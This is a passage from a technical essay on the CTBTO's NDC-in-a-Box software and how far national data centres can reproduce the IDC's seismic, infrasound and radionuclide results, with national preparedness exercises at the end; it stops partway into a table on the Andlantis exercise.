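SeisComP's *scautoloc* searches for new events using a grid of points covering the Earth, about five degrees apart, with extra points at depth where deep earthquakes happen. When an arrival doesn't fit any known event, the program calculates, for each grid point, when an event there would have had to happen to produce that arrival. It does the same for all the other unexplained arrivals. At most points the resulting times are scattered, but near the true source they cluster because the arrivals all started from the same place at the same moment.

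Because the grid is coarse, a cluster can also be a coincidence. To check, the program tries to calculate an exact location from the arrivals in the cluster. If they fit badly, it leaves each one out in turn to see whether the rest fit better. By default it reports an event only if at least six arrivals support it. This suits an earthquake service that wants few false alarms, but with that setting the program would never report an event that only one station detected, as NORSAR found for June 2020. An analyst would have to find such an event by hand.

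NET-VISA reaches its answer through probabilities. Researchers in machine learning started it after a CTBTO workshop in 2009 and developed it with IDC staff. It starts from individual arrivals, proposes an event that could explain each one, and then tries to improve the whole set by moving events, reassigning arrivals and deleting events that explain too little. Each event has a score that compares two probabilities:

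score = P(arrivals, if the event happened) / P(arrivals, if they are noise or echoes)

To calculate these, the program needs estimates of how often each station detects an event of a given size and distance, how often it produces false arrivals, and how far arrival times usually stray from predictions. At the IDC, these estimates came from recent events that analysts had reviewed. So if Vienna's analysts habitually discard a certain kind of weak arrival, for example, that can affect the program's statistics.

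The model also includes how often earthquakes happen in each place. A secret test might take place where earthquakes are rare, so the developers gave every location some probability, however quiet its history, and checked how much the location mattered. North Korea's 2013 test had a total score of 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, including −12.7 for its location. The location therefore makes almost no difference for a test that many stations recorded. But a tiny event with three or four arrivals would have a far smaller total, and a penalty of that size might determine whether the event appears at all.

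In 2025 the signatories' technical working group agreed that IDC analysts should start from NET-VISA's event list instead of the list from an association program written in the 1990s. The CTBTO says authorised users will also be able to get the new list. Poplavskiy and colleagues report that the version of NET-VISA in NDC-in-a-Box 7.2 is fully adapted to the suite and comes with a training script. A national centre can therefore train NET-VISA on past events it chooses and check whether a disputed event still appears.

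### Place, depth and size

With a group of arrivals in hand, the software has four unknowns to determine: the latitude, longitude and depth of the event, and the time it happened. For any guess, it can predict when the wave should have reached each station and compare this with the observed time. The difference is the residual:

rᵢ = tᵢ − t₀ − Tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the observed arrival time at station i, t₀ is the time of the event, and Tᵢ is the travel time from the guessed location. SeisComP passes the arrivals to the program LOCSAT, which adjusts the guess step by step to minimise the sum of the squared residuals, giving more weight to more precise readings.

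Suppose six arrivals miss their predicted times by half a second each, and a seventh by ten seconds. The root-mean-square residual is 3.8 seconds, which is over scautoloc's default limit of 3.5. When the program leaves out the seventh arrival, which probably belongs to something else, the residual drops to half a second, and six arrivals are still enough to report the event.

The location can be wrong even when agreement is good. By default, scautoloc uses a standard model in which the speed of seismic waves depends only on depth. If waves travel faster than the model assumes through the rock between the source and several stations on one side, they will reach those stations early, and the calculated location will move towards the stations. At eight kilometres a second, one second of error corresponds to eight kilometres on the ground. A state that knows its own region well can use better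 travel times, which is one of the main reasons to do a reanalysis.

Depth is the least reliable of the four results, although it matters a great deal here because a reliable depth of ten kilometres would rule out a nuclear test. A small change in depth shifts the arrival times at all distant stations by nearly the same amount, and the software can compensate by changing the time of the event. SeisComP's scautoloc reports a depth of 10 kilometres if that fits the data as well as the calculated depth. It also replaces very shallow depths with a minimum of 5 kilometres, partly because a depth of zero might suggest a quarry blast or another explosion. These defaults may suit a tsunami warning centre, but in test-ban work they could make an explosion look like an ordinary earthquake to an analyst who didn't know about them. A centre can change both values.

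To estimate the size, the software measures how far the ground moved. For the body-wave magnitude, mb, SeisComP uses the 30 seconds after the first arrival. The usual formula is:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T is the period of the wave, and Q corrects for the distance and depth of the event. The event's magnitude combines the values from several stations. A wave ten times larger adds one unit. An error of a factor of two in the amplitude changes the magnitude by only about 0.3, but that can considerably change an estimate of an explosion's yield. Poplavskiy and colleagues say work continues to make the suite's amplitude measurements agree with the IDC's.

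### What the analyst does in Geotool

The steps so far are automatic. An analyst can then open an event in Geotool, look at the recordings from each station and correct the software's mistakes. She might move an arrival that the detector marked too late, add one that it missed, or remove one that belongs to a different earthquake. She then recalculates the location and checks whether the residuals have improved. The IDC's analysts make the same kinds of corrections when they turn SEL3 into the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

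Ivan Henson, who co-wrote the 1995 Air Force report, was still working on Geotool almost three decades later. The programme of an *NDC-in-a-Box user group meeting* (Poplavskiy, Sommerer and colleagues, 2023) lists him under Naviog, the American company that develops Geotool for the CTBTO. Poplavskiy and colleagues mention the lack of a real-time display among Geotool's remaining gaps. The US national data centre has supplied the IDC with an analysis program that could become an alternative for manual review, and 25 national centres gave feedback on it in a trial that ended in July 2025.

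National data centres don't have to use Geotool. Venezuela's normally uses SEISAN, which includes more research programs than Geotool, according to *Comparisons between the interactive seismological analysis softwares SEISAN and Geotool* (2021). Using another program makes it harder to match Vienna's procedure exactly, but it can reveal errors caused by Geotool.

### Infrasound needs a different detector

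The suite's infrasound tool, DTK-GPMCC, detects signals by looking for agreement between sensors. PMCC stands for progressive multi-channel cross-correlation, and the G marks the graphical version. Infrasound stations constantly pick up ocean waves, volcanoes, aircraft and industry, as well as wind. Wind can produce a very strong reading at one sensor without being a sound wave, so a sudden rise in amplitude is a poor sign of a real signal.

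Cross-correlation means sliding one recording along another to find the shift at which they match best. (Seismologists also use it to compare a new event with an old one.) For a short stretch of data in a narrow band of frequencies, PMCC finds this shift for each pair among three sensors, A, B and C. If a real sound wave crossed all three, the shifts must be consistent:

Δt(A→B) + Δt(B→C) + Δt(C→A) ≈ 0

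For example, if a wave takes 1.2 seconds from A to B and 0.8 seconds from B to C, it takes 2.0 seconds from A to C. The shift from C back to A is therefore −2.0 seconds, and the three shifts add up to zero. Wind gusts at the three sensors might give shifts of 1.2, 0.8 and −1.4 seconds, which add up to 0.6, so the program rejects them. If the sum is close enough to zero, the program adds sensors further away and repeats the test. The wider spacing gives a more precise direction and speed.

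PMCC repeats this for different times and frequencies, then groups neighbouring results with similar directions and speeds into a single detection. The analyst can inspect and change the detections in DTK-GPMCC, and explore large numbers of them in a companion program, DIVA. A factory that hums all year shows up in DIVA as a long series of detections from the same direction, which the analyst can usually set aside.

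### Reading a radionuclide spectrum

A separate part of the suite handles radionuclide data, and its main program is iNSPIRE. IDC staff wrote it to replace several older tools. National centres received it in November 2020, half a year before the IDC began using it in operations, according to Gheddou's *Novel IDC software applications for Radionuclide data analysis*. The first release handled only xenon. Gheddou, Kalinowski and colleagues later added spectra from particle filters, as they describe in *iNSPIRE extension to particulates for unifying CTBTO radionuclide analysis software tools* (2023).

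Xenon is important because it is a noble gas. It reacts with almost nothing, so it can leak out of an underground test that keeps in everything else. Four isotopes matter for the treaty: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. When one of them decays, it often gives off an electron and a gamma or X-ray photon at almost the same moment. Many IMS detectors count only these pairs, which excludes most other radiation. The counts form a grid, with electron energy on one axis and photon energy on the other, and each isotope produces counts in known areas.

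*iNSPIRE*, by Gheddou, Kalinowski and colleagues, describes the steps an analyst follows to review a sample. She loads the sample and looks first at a panel of quality flags. She then checks the automatic results against the spectrum, corrects them and reprocesses the sample if necessary, and releases it. A normal sample gets a category, but she can release a sample without one if a fault has seriously damaged the measurement.

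To find how much of an isotope is present, the program adds up the counts in that isotope's area and subtracts those from other sources, such as the detector's surroundings, gas left from the previous sample, and other isotopes. If an area has 130 counts and a background measurement of the same length has 100, the excess is 30. Radioactive decay is random, though, so the uncertainty is about √(130 + 100), or 15. An excess only twice its uncertainty is weak evidence, especially when dozens of stations produce samples every day.

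### Where did the air come from?

If a station detects xenon-133, WebGRAPE helps the analyst find out where it might have come from. Wotawa and Becker explain the underlying calculation, as the CTBTO designed it in the 2000s, in *Atmospheric Transport Modeling and Data Fusion in Support of Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

For every air sample, a computer in Vienna releases imaginary particles at the station during the hours when it was drawing in air. A weather model named FLEXPART then moves them backwards through the recorded winds of the previous 14 days. Every three hours the computer notes how many are close to the ground in each square of a grid, one degree on a side. The more particles in a square, the more strongly a release there at that time would have affected the sample. These numbers are the sensitivities M in the equation:

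c = Σ Mᵢⱼₙ Sᵢⱼₙ

Here c is the concentration at the station, S is the amount released, i and j identify the square, and n is the time step. The analyst can use the equation in both directions. If she suspects a particular place and time, she enters a release there and calculates the concentration each station should have measured. Wotawa and Becker did this for North Korea's first test in October 2006, assuming a release of 1.3 × 10¹⁵ becquerels of xenon-133, which corresponds to a one-kiloton underground explosion. (A becquerel is one decay per second.) They predicted two peaks of about 0.5 millibecquerels per cubic metre at Yellowknife in northern Canada. The station there recorded two peaks with a maximum of about 0.7 millibecquerels per cubic metre, two days earlier than predicted. That is a good match for air that had crossed the Pacific, but a two-day error could easily lead an analyst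 to the wrong country if she were tracing the air backwards without other evidence.

If she doesn't know the source, WebGRAPE tries every combination of place and time. A one-degree grid has 64,800 squares, and 14 days contain 112 three-hour steps, so there are more than seven million possible sources. For each one, the program predicts the measurements at the stations and calculates how well they correlate with the real ones. The squares with the highest correlation form the possible source region. She can then plot seismic events on the map and see whether any fall inside that region.

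The method worked well on a release whose source was known. In October 1994, European scientists released 340 kilograms of a harmless tracer gas from a chimney in Brittany. Using data from only five stations, Wotawa and Becker got what they call an excellent result for this release and a good one for a second release that November. But the search assumes a single source in a single square. Nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon-133, so the assumption is wrong when a sample contains gas from several of them.

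The arrangement also limits how independent a state's check can be. WebGRAPE doesn't calculate the sensitivities it uses. Another program in the suite, srsget, downloads them from Vienna. A national centre that repeats the search with the IDC's sensitivities will repeat any error in the winds used to calculate them. But the CTBTO can also ask weather centres that belong to the World Meteorological Organization to do the backward calculation with their own models, and WebGRAPE can import the results. In two trials with invented releases, in 2003 and 2005, the average over all the models came closer to the true location than the results of the individual models. A state with a capable weather service could also run its own model.

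### Who wrote it, and who can read it?

With the source code, a state's own specialists can find out why a program rejected an arrival or reported a depth of 10 kilometres. If they could run the program but not read its code, a rerun wouldn't reveal a mistake in it.

| Component | Who writes it | What a state can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SeisComP | GFZ and gempa, a company in Potsdam that SeisComP's developers founded | Everything: the source code is public |
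| Extra SeisComP modules for IMS formats and IDC methods | Mostly gempa, for the CTBTO | Only designated users receive them |
| NET-VISA | Academic researchers and IDC staff | In 2020 the developers planned an open-source licence, but only for authorised users |
| Geotool | Naviog, United States | Comes with the suite, with no open licence announced |
| DTK-GPMCC and DIVA | CEA, the French atomic energy commission | Come with the suite, with no open licence announced |
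| iNSPIRE and GRANDSim | IDC staff | Built with open-source tools, but only designated users receive them |
| WebGRAPE | IDC staff | Only authorised users have access, though FLEXPART's code is public |

Some parts of SeisComP once needed a special licence, and the CTBTO had to sign an agreement with GFZ before adding it to the suite. GFZ explains that all of SeisComP has been under the GNU Affero General Public License since version 4, released in April 2020. Anyone may read, change and share the code, and whoever distributes a changed version must also provide its source. A state that doubts the copy from Vienna can therefore download the public source for version 6.6.3, the one in NDC-in-a-Box 7.2, build the program itself and run both copies on the same day of data. If the settings match but the arrivals differ, something is wrong with one of the copies.

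The suite's additions to SeisComP are harder to examine, and they include the tools that imitate the IDC's methods, which are the methods a state would most want to understand. The treaty obliges the IDC to explain its techniques, but a state can't find mistakes in the code from a written description.

The origin of the closed programs could also trouble some governments. Geotool began as a US military project, and the CEA, which writes the infrasound tools, also designs France's nuclear warheads. I know of no evidence that anyone has tampered with these programs, and both organisations have good reasons to want accurate monitoring. Still, a government that the United States had accused of a secret test might not want to base its defence on an American program whose source code it couldn't read.

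Licences can also stop a state from getting a tool at all. The IDC used to simulate its particle detectors with a program that contained MCNP, an American code for modelling radiation. The simulation corrects for cases in which two gamma rays from one decay hit the detector together and look like a single ray of higher energy. Because MCNP needs a licence, Gheddou says, the IDC couldn't include the program in NDC-in-a-Box, so national centres didn't have it. IDC staff wrote a replacement, GRANDSim, using Geant4, a free simulation toolkit, and included it in version 7.2 of NDC-in-a-Box. Similarly, *Web-Grape Internet Based Service as an Interactive Tool That Allows for Post-Processing* (Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Sommerer and Slinkard, 2023) presents an online version of WebGRAPE that doesn't need commercial software on the user's computer.

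The IDC says it wants fully open-source radionuclide software for itself and the national centres. In its documents, "open source" often seems to mean that a program uses free components and costs nothing to run, not necessarily that its code is published. The difference may matter little in practice for iNSPIRE, which is written in Python. Python programs usually reach the user as readable text, so a national specialist can probably follow what iNSPIRE does.

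A state can also test a closed program from outside. It can add an artificial signal of known size to a quiet recording, see whether the program finds it, and then weaken the signal until the program no longer does. It can give the same arrivals to Geotool and SEISAN and compare the locations they calculate. SeisComP's playback mode makes such tests easier because it processes stored recordings through the same steps as live data. These tests are good at catching ordinary mistakes, but they would probably miss a fault that affected only one region or one kind of signal, unless someone suspected it and tested for it.

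## How closely can a state reproduce Vienna's results?

A state can't yet reproduce the IDC's event lists by running IMS recordings through NDC-in-a-Box, though it will usually find the larger events in roughly the right places. The lists differ most on small events, which are the most likely to cause a dispute.

The IDC wants the suite to reproduce its results. In September 2025 Keda and colleagues told a CTBTO conference that the suite includes the IDC's functions "(in principle)", so national centres can reproduce the IDC's products. *NDC-in-a-Box (NIAB) results of work in Australian NDC* (Nikolova, Nadri and colleagues, 2025) also describes an effort to give states software to "independently reproduce" the IDC's catalogue. But Keda and colleagues list as an area for improvement that the suite "needs to (eventually) replicate" the results of the IDC's operational software.

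For seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data, this improvement depends on the IDC re-engineering its software, a project that began in 2011 and was still under way in 2025. Until the project ends, matching Vienna exactly would presumably mean copying programs that the IDC intends to replace.

The radionuclide tools come closer to reproducing Vienna's results. According to Keda and colleagues, iNSPIRE matches the IDC's operational software in versions 7.2 and 7.3 of the suite, so an analyst at a national centre can review a spectrum with the same program as an analyst in Vienna. But the suite still has no way to get the same automatic results as the IDC, so the two analysts may start from different lists of peaks and isotopes.

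National centres have tested how closely the waveform tools can reproduce the IDC's results. Spiliopoulos and Nikolova (2021), in *NDC testing of the NET-VISA application integrated with SeisComP3*, tried to reproduce VSEL3, the automatic list the IDC makes with NET-VISA. They used IMS data and the suite's own detector, and judged the match satisfactory.

*Extended-NDC-in-a-Box experience at the Israel National Data Center*, by Ben Horin, Bregman and colleagues, reports that over about 30 days in 2019 their system automatically located 187 of the 228 REB events with magnitudes above 4.5, or 82 per cent. They counted a match if the two solutions lay within 60 seconds and one degree (about 111 kilometres) of each other. Missing 41 events of that size is a lot, but the system required at least six or eight stations for each event, and the team planned to lower that number. They had also imported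 arrivals at the primary IMS stations from a copy of the IDC's database, so we can tell little from the result about whether SeisComP would have detected the same signals by itself.

### Two centres with the same software

The closest thing to a full rerun took place in 2000. The prototype centre in Arlington kept operating for some months after Vienna took over, nominally with the same software and data. Israelsson's *Comparison of PIDC and IDC Event Bulletins* compares the two centres' results from 7 March to 6 July, including 35 days of reviewed bulletins.

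About 80 per cent of the reviewed events matched, while 9 per cent appeared only in Arlington's bulletin and 11 per cent only in Vienna's. In the automatic lists, more than 90 per cent of events located with more than five arrivals matched, and most of the unmatched events had three or fewer. A national centre today runs different programs from the IDC, so it would probably match fewer small events.

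Some of the differences came from missing data. On 23 of the 122 days, at least three of the 16 main arrays sent noticeably more data to one centre than to the other, and the lists matched less well on those days. If a station's data are missing when the software makes SEL1, the association program may group the other arrivals differently, and SEL3 may still differ after the data have arrived.

A national centre can run into this problem even if it downloads everything. *IDCDACS* (Ertl, Boresch and colleagues, 2015) describes how the IDC's control system starts processing a stretch of data when, for example, enough has arrived or a set time has passed. A state that fetches the same hour a week later may receive recordings that came too late for Vienna's automatic run. It then has better data than the IDC's software had, but won't get the same list. To rerun the processing exactly, it would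 need to know which data the IDC had at each stage.

Settings caused further differences. In late March 2000 Arlington changed how its software formed beams for ARCES, an array in northern Norway, but Vienna did not. The share of matching arrivals at ARCES then fell from almost 100 per cent to about 80 per cent and stayed there. The centres also requested data from different auxiliary stations. Three Russian stations never appeared in Vienna's SEL3, probably because Vienna hadn't asked for their data. Poplavskiy and colleagues describe monthly updates of settings, which should prevent many such differences today.

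### Weak signals and different programs

A small difference in detection can remove an event. To enter the REB, an event needs arrivals at three or more primary stations, among other criteria. Suppose a small explosion produces signal-to-noise ratios of 8, 5 and 3.1 at three stations. A detector with a threshold of 3 triggers at all three. If another centre's filter lets through slightly more noise, the last ratio might be 2.9, which leaves only two arrivals, too few for the REB.

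Vienna's thresholds also exclude real events. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) examines more than 5,000 REB events in a region that includes parts of western China and eastern Kazakhstan, and estimates that the bulletin is complete there only down to about magnitude 4.0. In earlier experiments, IDC analysts reviewed lists of possible events made by comparing new recordings with those of past events. They confirmed 50 to 70 per cent more events than the REB contained, and all the additional events met the IDC's criteria. A state that uses this more sensitive method could therefore be right when its results differ from Vienna's.

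The choice of association program matters just as much. Pejic and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *International Monitoring System's Detection and Screening Capability in Australia*, compared two IDC lists for the Australian region from late May to December 2018. The older Global Association program produced SEL3, which had 1,309 events, while NET-VISA's list had 326. Yet NET-VISA's list matched at least as many events in Australia's national earthquake catalogue as SEL3 did.

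*Evaluation of NET-VISA association and location performance using Ground Truth events* (Bondár, Le Bras and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison, using events from 2013 whose true locations seismologists knew to within five kilometres. Of 292 such events, 150, mostly small local ones, were in none of the IDC's lists. Of the other 142, SEL3 contained 98, the analysts' list 125 and NET-VISA's list 129. NET-VISA's locations were much less accurate, with a median error of 45 kilometres, compared with 10 kilometres for the analysts' locations.

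The programs also have different standards for what counts as an event. *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) notes that NET-VISA forms some events that don't meet the IDC's criteria. So if a centre compares its own NET-VISA output with SEL3, many of the differences will come from the programs rather than the recordings.

Neither program found any events in the Pilbara, a mining region in Western Australia. Pejic and Spiliopoulos suggest that NET-VISA found none because it was trained on the analysts' list, which had no events there. They recommend training it on national catalogues instead. This would probably make it better at monitoring Australia, but would also move Australia's results further from Vienna's.

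### One set of arrivals, two locations

Two centres can agree on every arrival and still put the event in different places if they use different travel-time models.

Suppose an event happens on the straight line between two stations 1,000 kilometres apart, and the first wave reaches both at the same moment. In one centre's model, waves travel at 8.0 kilometres a second everywhere. In that model, the event was midway, 500 kilometres from each station, and the wave took 62.5 seconds to arrive.

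Another centre's model has faster rock on the way to the western station and slower rock on the way to the eastern one, with average speeds of 8.2 and 7.8 kilometres a second. If x is the distance to the western station, equal travel times require:

x / 8.2 = (1,000 − x) / 7.8

This gives x = 512.5 kilometres. The wave again takes 62.5 seconds in both directions. The two locations are 12.5 kilometres apart, but both models fit the arrivals perfectly and give the same time for the event, so the arrivals alone can't show which model is right. With more stations, the more accurate model will often fit better, but not always.

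Seismologists can test the models on events whose true locations they know. In *Updates to the Regional Seismic Travel Time (RSTT) Model*, Begnaud and colleagues (2021) relocated 1,395 such events using only the REB's arrival times for Pn, a wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle. The median error was 18.6 kilometres with IASPEI91, a standard model in which wave speed varies only with depth. It was 18.2 kilometres with the IDC's older regional corrections and 14.7 kilometres with RSTT, in which wave speed also varies from place to place.

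RSTT wasn't better for every kind of wave. For 62 events relocated using only waves that travel through the crust, the median error was 17.5 kilometres with RSTT and 15.8 with IASPEI91.

Saragiotis, Le Bras and Kasmi (2022), in *Improving event location accuracy at the IDC using RSTT-based travel time corrections*, report that the IDC has since begun correcting its travel times with RSTT, which has made its locations more precise, especially in Australia and Africa. According to Sandia National Laboratories, such corrections existed for only about a third of the IMS before US laboratories delivered an update in April 2020. A centre's locations will therefore differ from current bulletins if it still uses plain IASPEI91, and from the original bulletins if it reruns old events with RSTT.

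RSTT is available to every national centre. If a state adopts it, its results will probably match Vienna's more often, but some will match only because both sets of results contain the same errors.

### The same event, a different size

Magnitudes differ even more easily than locations. Israelsson called two reviewed events "equal" if their map positions and depths each agreed within ten kilometres. Even among these pairs, the body-wave magnitudes agreed within 0.1 for only 55 per cent, mainly because the two centres had averaged over different stations. If three stations give magnitudes of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.5, for example, the average is 4.2, but without the third station it is 4.05.

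Centres may also measure the same signal differently. *Comparative Analysis of Picked Up Arrival Times and Amplitudes of Regional Seismic Phases* (Sinyeva and Mikhailova, 2013) found that amplitudes in the Kazakh national bulletin were systematically larger than those in the REB. Almaty measured amplitudes between 0.6 and 1.9 cycles a second, while the IDC used 2 to 4 cycles a second for its local magnitudes. The different frequency bands account for at least part of the discrepancy.

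The suite now allows a closer comparison. Nikolova and colleagues say the version Australia has used since 2025 calculates the same types of magnitude as the IDC, both automatically and during an analyst's review, though the underlying amplitudes may not fully match the IDC's yet.

### Why nobody can rerun the analysts

A state could in principle match all of this software, but not the analysts' decisions in the REB. According to Kitov, about 60 per cent of the bulletin's events begin as events in SEL3, and the rest come from other procedures, including analysts' searches from scratch. Pejic and Spiliopoulos say that analysts have to correct nearly all the events that begin in SEL3 by hand.

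Israelsson's comparison shows roughly how much these decisions matter. About a quarter of the events that appeared in only one reviewed bulletin came from an automatic event that the other centre's software hadn't found. Analysts had added another quarter. The remaining half had appeared in some form in both automatic lists, but only one centre's analysts kept them. Often those analysts had added an arrival from another station. In a few cases they had hardly changed the automatic solution, so the two centres disagreed about whether it was good enough.

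Some of this came from working habits. Arlington's analysts normally filtered a recording before they marked an arrival, while Vienna's used the unfiltered recording if they could. Arlington's times were about 0.3 seconds later on average. Arlington had about four analysts and Vienna about twelve, and in Vienna a lead analyst checked each event after the first review. Written rules can reduce such differences, but analysts still have to judge whether a faint wiggle is a signal or noise.

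The IDC could record every change an analyst makes and let states replay the changes. The replay would reproduce the REB, but it wouldn't show whether the analyst was right. A national analyst learns more from a reanalysis, in which she opens the recording for each arrival the REB lists for an event and decides for herself whether a signal is there. She should expect to disagree with the REB sometimes.

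### What national bulletins show

National centres usually have many more stations in their own region than the IMS does, so their bulletins list many more events there. Mukambayev, Mikhailova and Smirnov, in *Contribution of Kazakhstan's Stations of the International Monitoring System*, counted 13,839 seismic events in Central Asia in the Kazakh bulletin and 398 in the REB for 2016 and 2017. Yet each bulletin missed some events large enough that it should have included them.

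Sinyeva and Mikhailova compared individual arrivals, which is more revealing because both centres were analysing recordings from the same stations. For 2009, the two bulletins had 499 Pn arrivals at Makanchi in common. Most of the arrival times agreed within a second, but for weak signals they could differ by up to eight seconds. They then rechecked the recordings with the largest differences and found mistakes at both centres.

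Almaty's solution for a small earthquake on 15 April 2009 was about 750 kilometres north of the REB's location. It fitted Almaty's own readings at Makanchi perfectly, but its predicted arrival times were off by 37 seconds at a station in Mongolia and 127 seconds at one in Thailand. The REB's solution was off by less than two seconds at both, so Almaty's location was clearly wrong.

For 24 September, the REB wrongly listed two events of about magnitude 4.5, eight seconds apart and in almost the same place. A Kazakh station outside the IMS, only 250 kilometres away, had recorded one event. Vienna's analysts had mistaken several waves from a single earthquake for a second earthquake.

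Other comparisons cover more events but explain less. Kebede and Koch (2009), in *The contribution of NDC bulletins to quality assessments of the REB*, found 25 events that appeared in both the Romanian bulletin and the REB for 2007 and 2008. The two bulletins' locations differed by less than 0.3 degrees, or about 33 kilometres, for all but one event. The IDC's magnitudes were about one unit lower on average, but the bulletins used different types of magnitude, so the gap isn't necessarily an error.

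*Quality Assessment of the Reviewed Event Bulletin* (Koch, 2015) compared the REB with the International Seismological Centre's global bulletin. For events from 2008 to 2012 that appeared in both, the two locations were within half a degree of each other in 90 per cent of cases and within one degree in 95 per cent. The International Seismological Centre had also rejected a growing number of REB events as fictitious, so a state that can't find one of Vienna's events shouldn't assume its own software has failed.

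### What should count as agreement?

These percentages depend on what each researcher accepted as a match.

| Comparison | Rule for a match | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arlington and Vienna, reviewed bulletins (Israelsson) | Two shared arrivals and locations within 20°, or at least half of both events' main arrivals shared | About 80% of events |
| Israeli automatic list and REB (Ben Horin and colleagues) | Within 60 seconds and 1° | 82% of REB events above magnitude 4.5 |
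| NET-VISA and events with known locations (Bondár and colleagues) | Within 2 minutes and 5° of latitude and longitude, plus a manual check for shared arrivals | 91% of the 142 events in at least one IDC list |
| SEL3 and the Australian catalogue (Pejic and Spiliopoulos) | Within 200 km and 60 seconds | 21 events |
| The same two lists | Within 200 km and 10 seconds | 10 events |

A true rerun of an automatic list should produce identical output, so even a small unexplained difference is worth investigating. A state can't apply this standard to SEL3 with the current waveform tools.

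For a reanalysis, a better standard is whether the results agree within their uncertainties. Seismologists usually draw an error ellipse around a location, often one meant to contain the true location 90 per cent of the time. If two such ellipses don't overlap, at least one has missed the true location. This should happen for at most 20 per cent of events, since each centre's ellipses should miss 10 per cent. In the Romanian comparison, Kebede and Koch found that 32 per cent of the pairs did not overlap. If both centres drew 90 per cent ellipses, at least one of them probably drew its ellipses too small, although 25 events are too few to be sure. A centre can also pass this test with imprecise locations, because very large ellipses will overlap with any others.

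Radionuclide laboratories use a similar test, the zeta score. It divides the difference between two concentrations by their combined uncertainty:

ζ = (A₁ − A₂) / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one centre measures 10 ± 2 units and another measures 13 ± 2, the results differ by 30 per cent, but the magnitude of ζ is only about 1.1. Laboratories normally accept magnitudes up to 2.

Stasic and Laban, in *Results of the Automated and Interactive Radionuclide Reports comparison*, used both kinds of test in September 2024, when seven national centres analysed the same samples as the IDC. For isotopes relevant to the treaty, only 62 per cent of the concentrations in the IDC's reviewed reports were within 5 per cent of the national centres' average, against a target of 98 per cent, but all of them passed the zeta test. The centres had used different settings and isotope libraries. They also hadn't subtracted the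 blank filter as the IDC does, so Stasic and Laban had to undo the subtraction in the IDC's figures before comparing them.

Stasic and Laban also compared which isotopes each side identified. Thirty-four relevant identifications each appeared in at least half of the national centres' automatic reports, but the IDC's automatic reports contained only 13 of them. After analysts reviewed the samples, the national list shrank to 13, and the IDC's reviewed reports contained all of them. Many of the other 21 may therefore have been false alarms in the national software. The IDC's reviewed reports also contained 62 identifications that the national list lacked. Without samples of known content, nobody can tell which side was right about those, so Stasic and Laban recommend using artificial spectra next time.

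A government may care only about whether its experts reach the same conclusion as the IDC, and close agreement on the measurements doesn't guarantee that they will. Israelsson compared how the two centres had screened events that appeared in both their bulletins for 13 days in 2000. The centres put about 70 per cent of these events in the same category. Both screened out 182 events as probably natural, but 39 more were screened out by only one centre. About half of those 39 disagreements arose from a comparison of surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes, in which a small difference in either magnitude can change the result.

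Two analyses can also reach the same conclusion when one contains a serious error. Almaty's and Vienna's locations for the earthquake of 15 April 2009 were 750 kilometres apart. Both were in China, so the two centres would have named the same country if the event had been a suspected test. But the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors who relied on Almaty's location would have searched the wrong part of China.

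## Can national data centres do this work in practice?

The centre in Almaty made the 750-kilometre error in its bulletin despite having its own arrays and years of practice, and many signatories have neither. North Korea's last test was in 2017, so newer analysts have had no real test to learn from. Germany's national data centre has let analysts practise on invented tests since 2007.

### Practising on invented violations

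The German centre is part of the Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources in Hanover. For an NDC Preparedness Exercise, its staff usually start with a real seismic event, so that participants have genuine recordings to work with. They have to invent the release of radioactivity, calculate where the wind would have carried it, and tell participants what each IMS station would have measured.

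*The National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise NPE 2012* (Gestermann, Hartmann and colleagues, 2013) describes one such puzzle. The organisers picked an event from the REB and pretended that it had released iodine and xenon, without telling participants which event. They also added xenon from two background sources. Participants had to trace the air backwards and list the REB events in the region it might have come from. They used the ratios between the xenon isotopes to estimate roughly when the release had happened, and compared the signals of the remaining events with those of mining blasts. The exercises also test the IDC, because the centres find out whether its products contain what they need.

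The main question in the 2013 exercise was whether radioactivity and a seismic event were linked. Ross, Hartmann and colleagues (2015) describe the scenario in *Disclosure of the National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise 2013 radionuclide release*. An invented state drew attention to radioactivity at IMS stations in Europe and Asia, and suggested a link with a seismic event on 4 September 2013 in Frisia, a second invented state, on the North Sea coast.

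Participants received simulated measurements. The first were a little iodine-131 in Vienna on 8 September and some xenon-133 at Schauinsland, in south-western Germany, three days later. The clearest readings came from Stockholm and Spitsbergen in the middle of the month. The organisers also gave out extra information so that more centres could take part. Each centre had to find the seismic event, trace the radioactivity to its source and decide whether the two were connected. If they were, the centre's government might have grounds to request an on-site inspection in Frisia.

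The event in Frisia and the radioactivity were not connected. The event was an induced earthquake, the kind that gas extraction or other human activity can trigger. The radioactivity came from a reactor 600 kilometres away in a neighbouring country.

Six hundred kilometres is a short distance for this kind of work. Air travels that far in about 17 hours at a wind speed of ten metres a second, so an error of less than a day in the calculated path could have moved the apparent source from the reactor to Frisia. Wotawa and Becker's prediction for Yellowknife after North Korea's first test was off by two days, though over a much longer route. The proportions of isotopes offered a separate clue. They usually differ between a reactor and an explosion, because a reactor builds up its radioactive material over months and an explosion creates it in an instant.

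*The National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise NPE 2019* (Ross, Gestermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a scenario that was not another false alarm. The invented state of Raetia announced a reactor incident, and participants received simulated concentrations of particles and noble gases. They had to check whether the figures fitted the announcement and search for seismic events in the possible source region. A neighbour, Eastria, then produced its own measurements and asked the IDC for expert analysis, as a real state could under paragraph 20(c) of the Protocol.

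In the solution given by Ross, Steinberg and colleagues in *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024*, Raetia had carried out a nuclear test and deliberately released particles at the reactor to draw attention away from the test's xenon. The German and Italian organisers had altered recordings of a shallow earthquake at Lake Constance to look like an explosion. A centre that looked only at the particles might well have accepted Raetia's story, since the particles did come from the reactor.

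### False evidence from Andlantis

The exercises then lapsed for several years because there were no in-person NDC workshops to go with them. They resumed in March 2024, when the data centre of an invented state called Andlantis asked on the NDCs' online forum for help with recordings from its ocean-floor seismometers. It then released evidence in stages, all of it suggesting that its southern neighbour, Bezores, had tested a nuclear weapon.

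| Evidence | What it suggested | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
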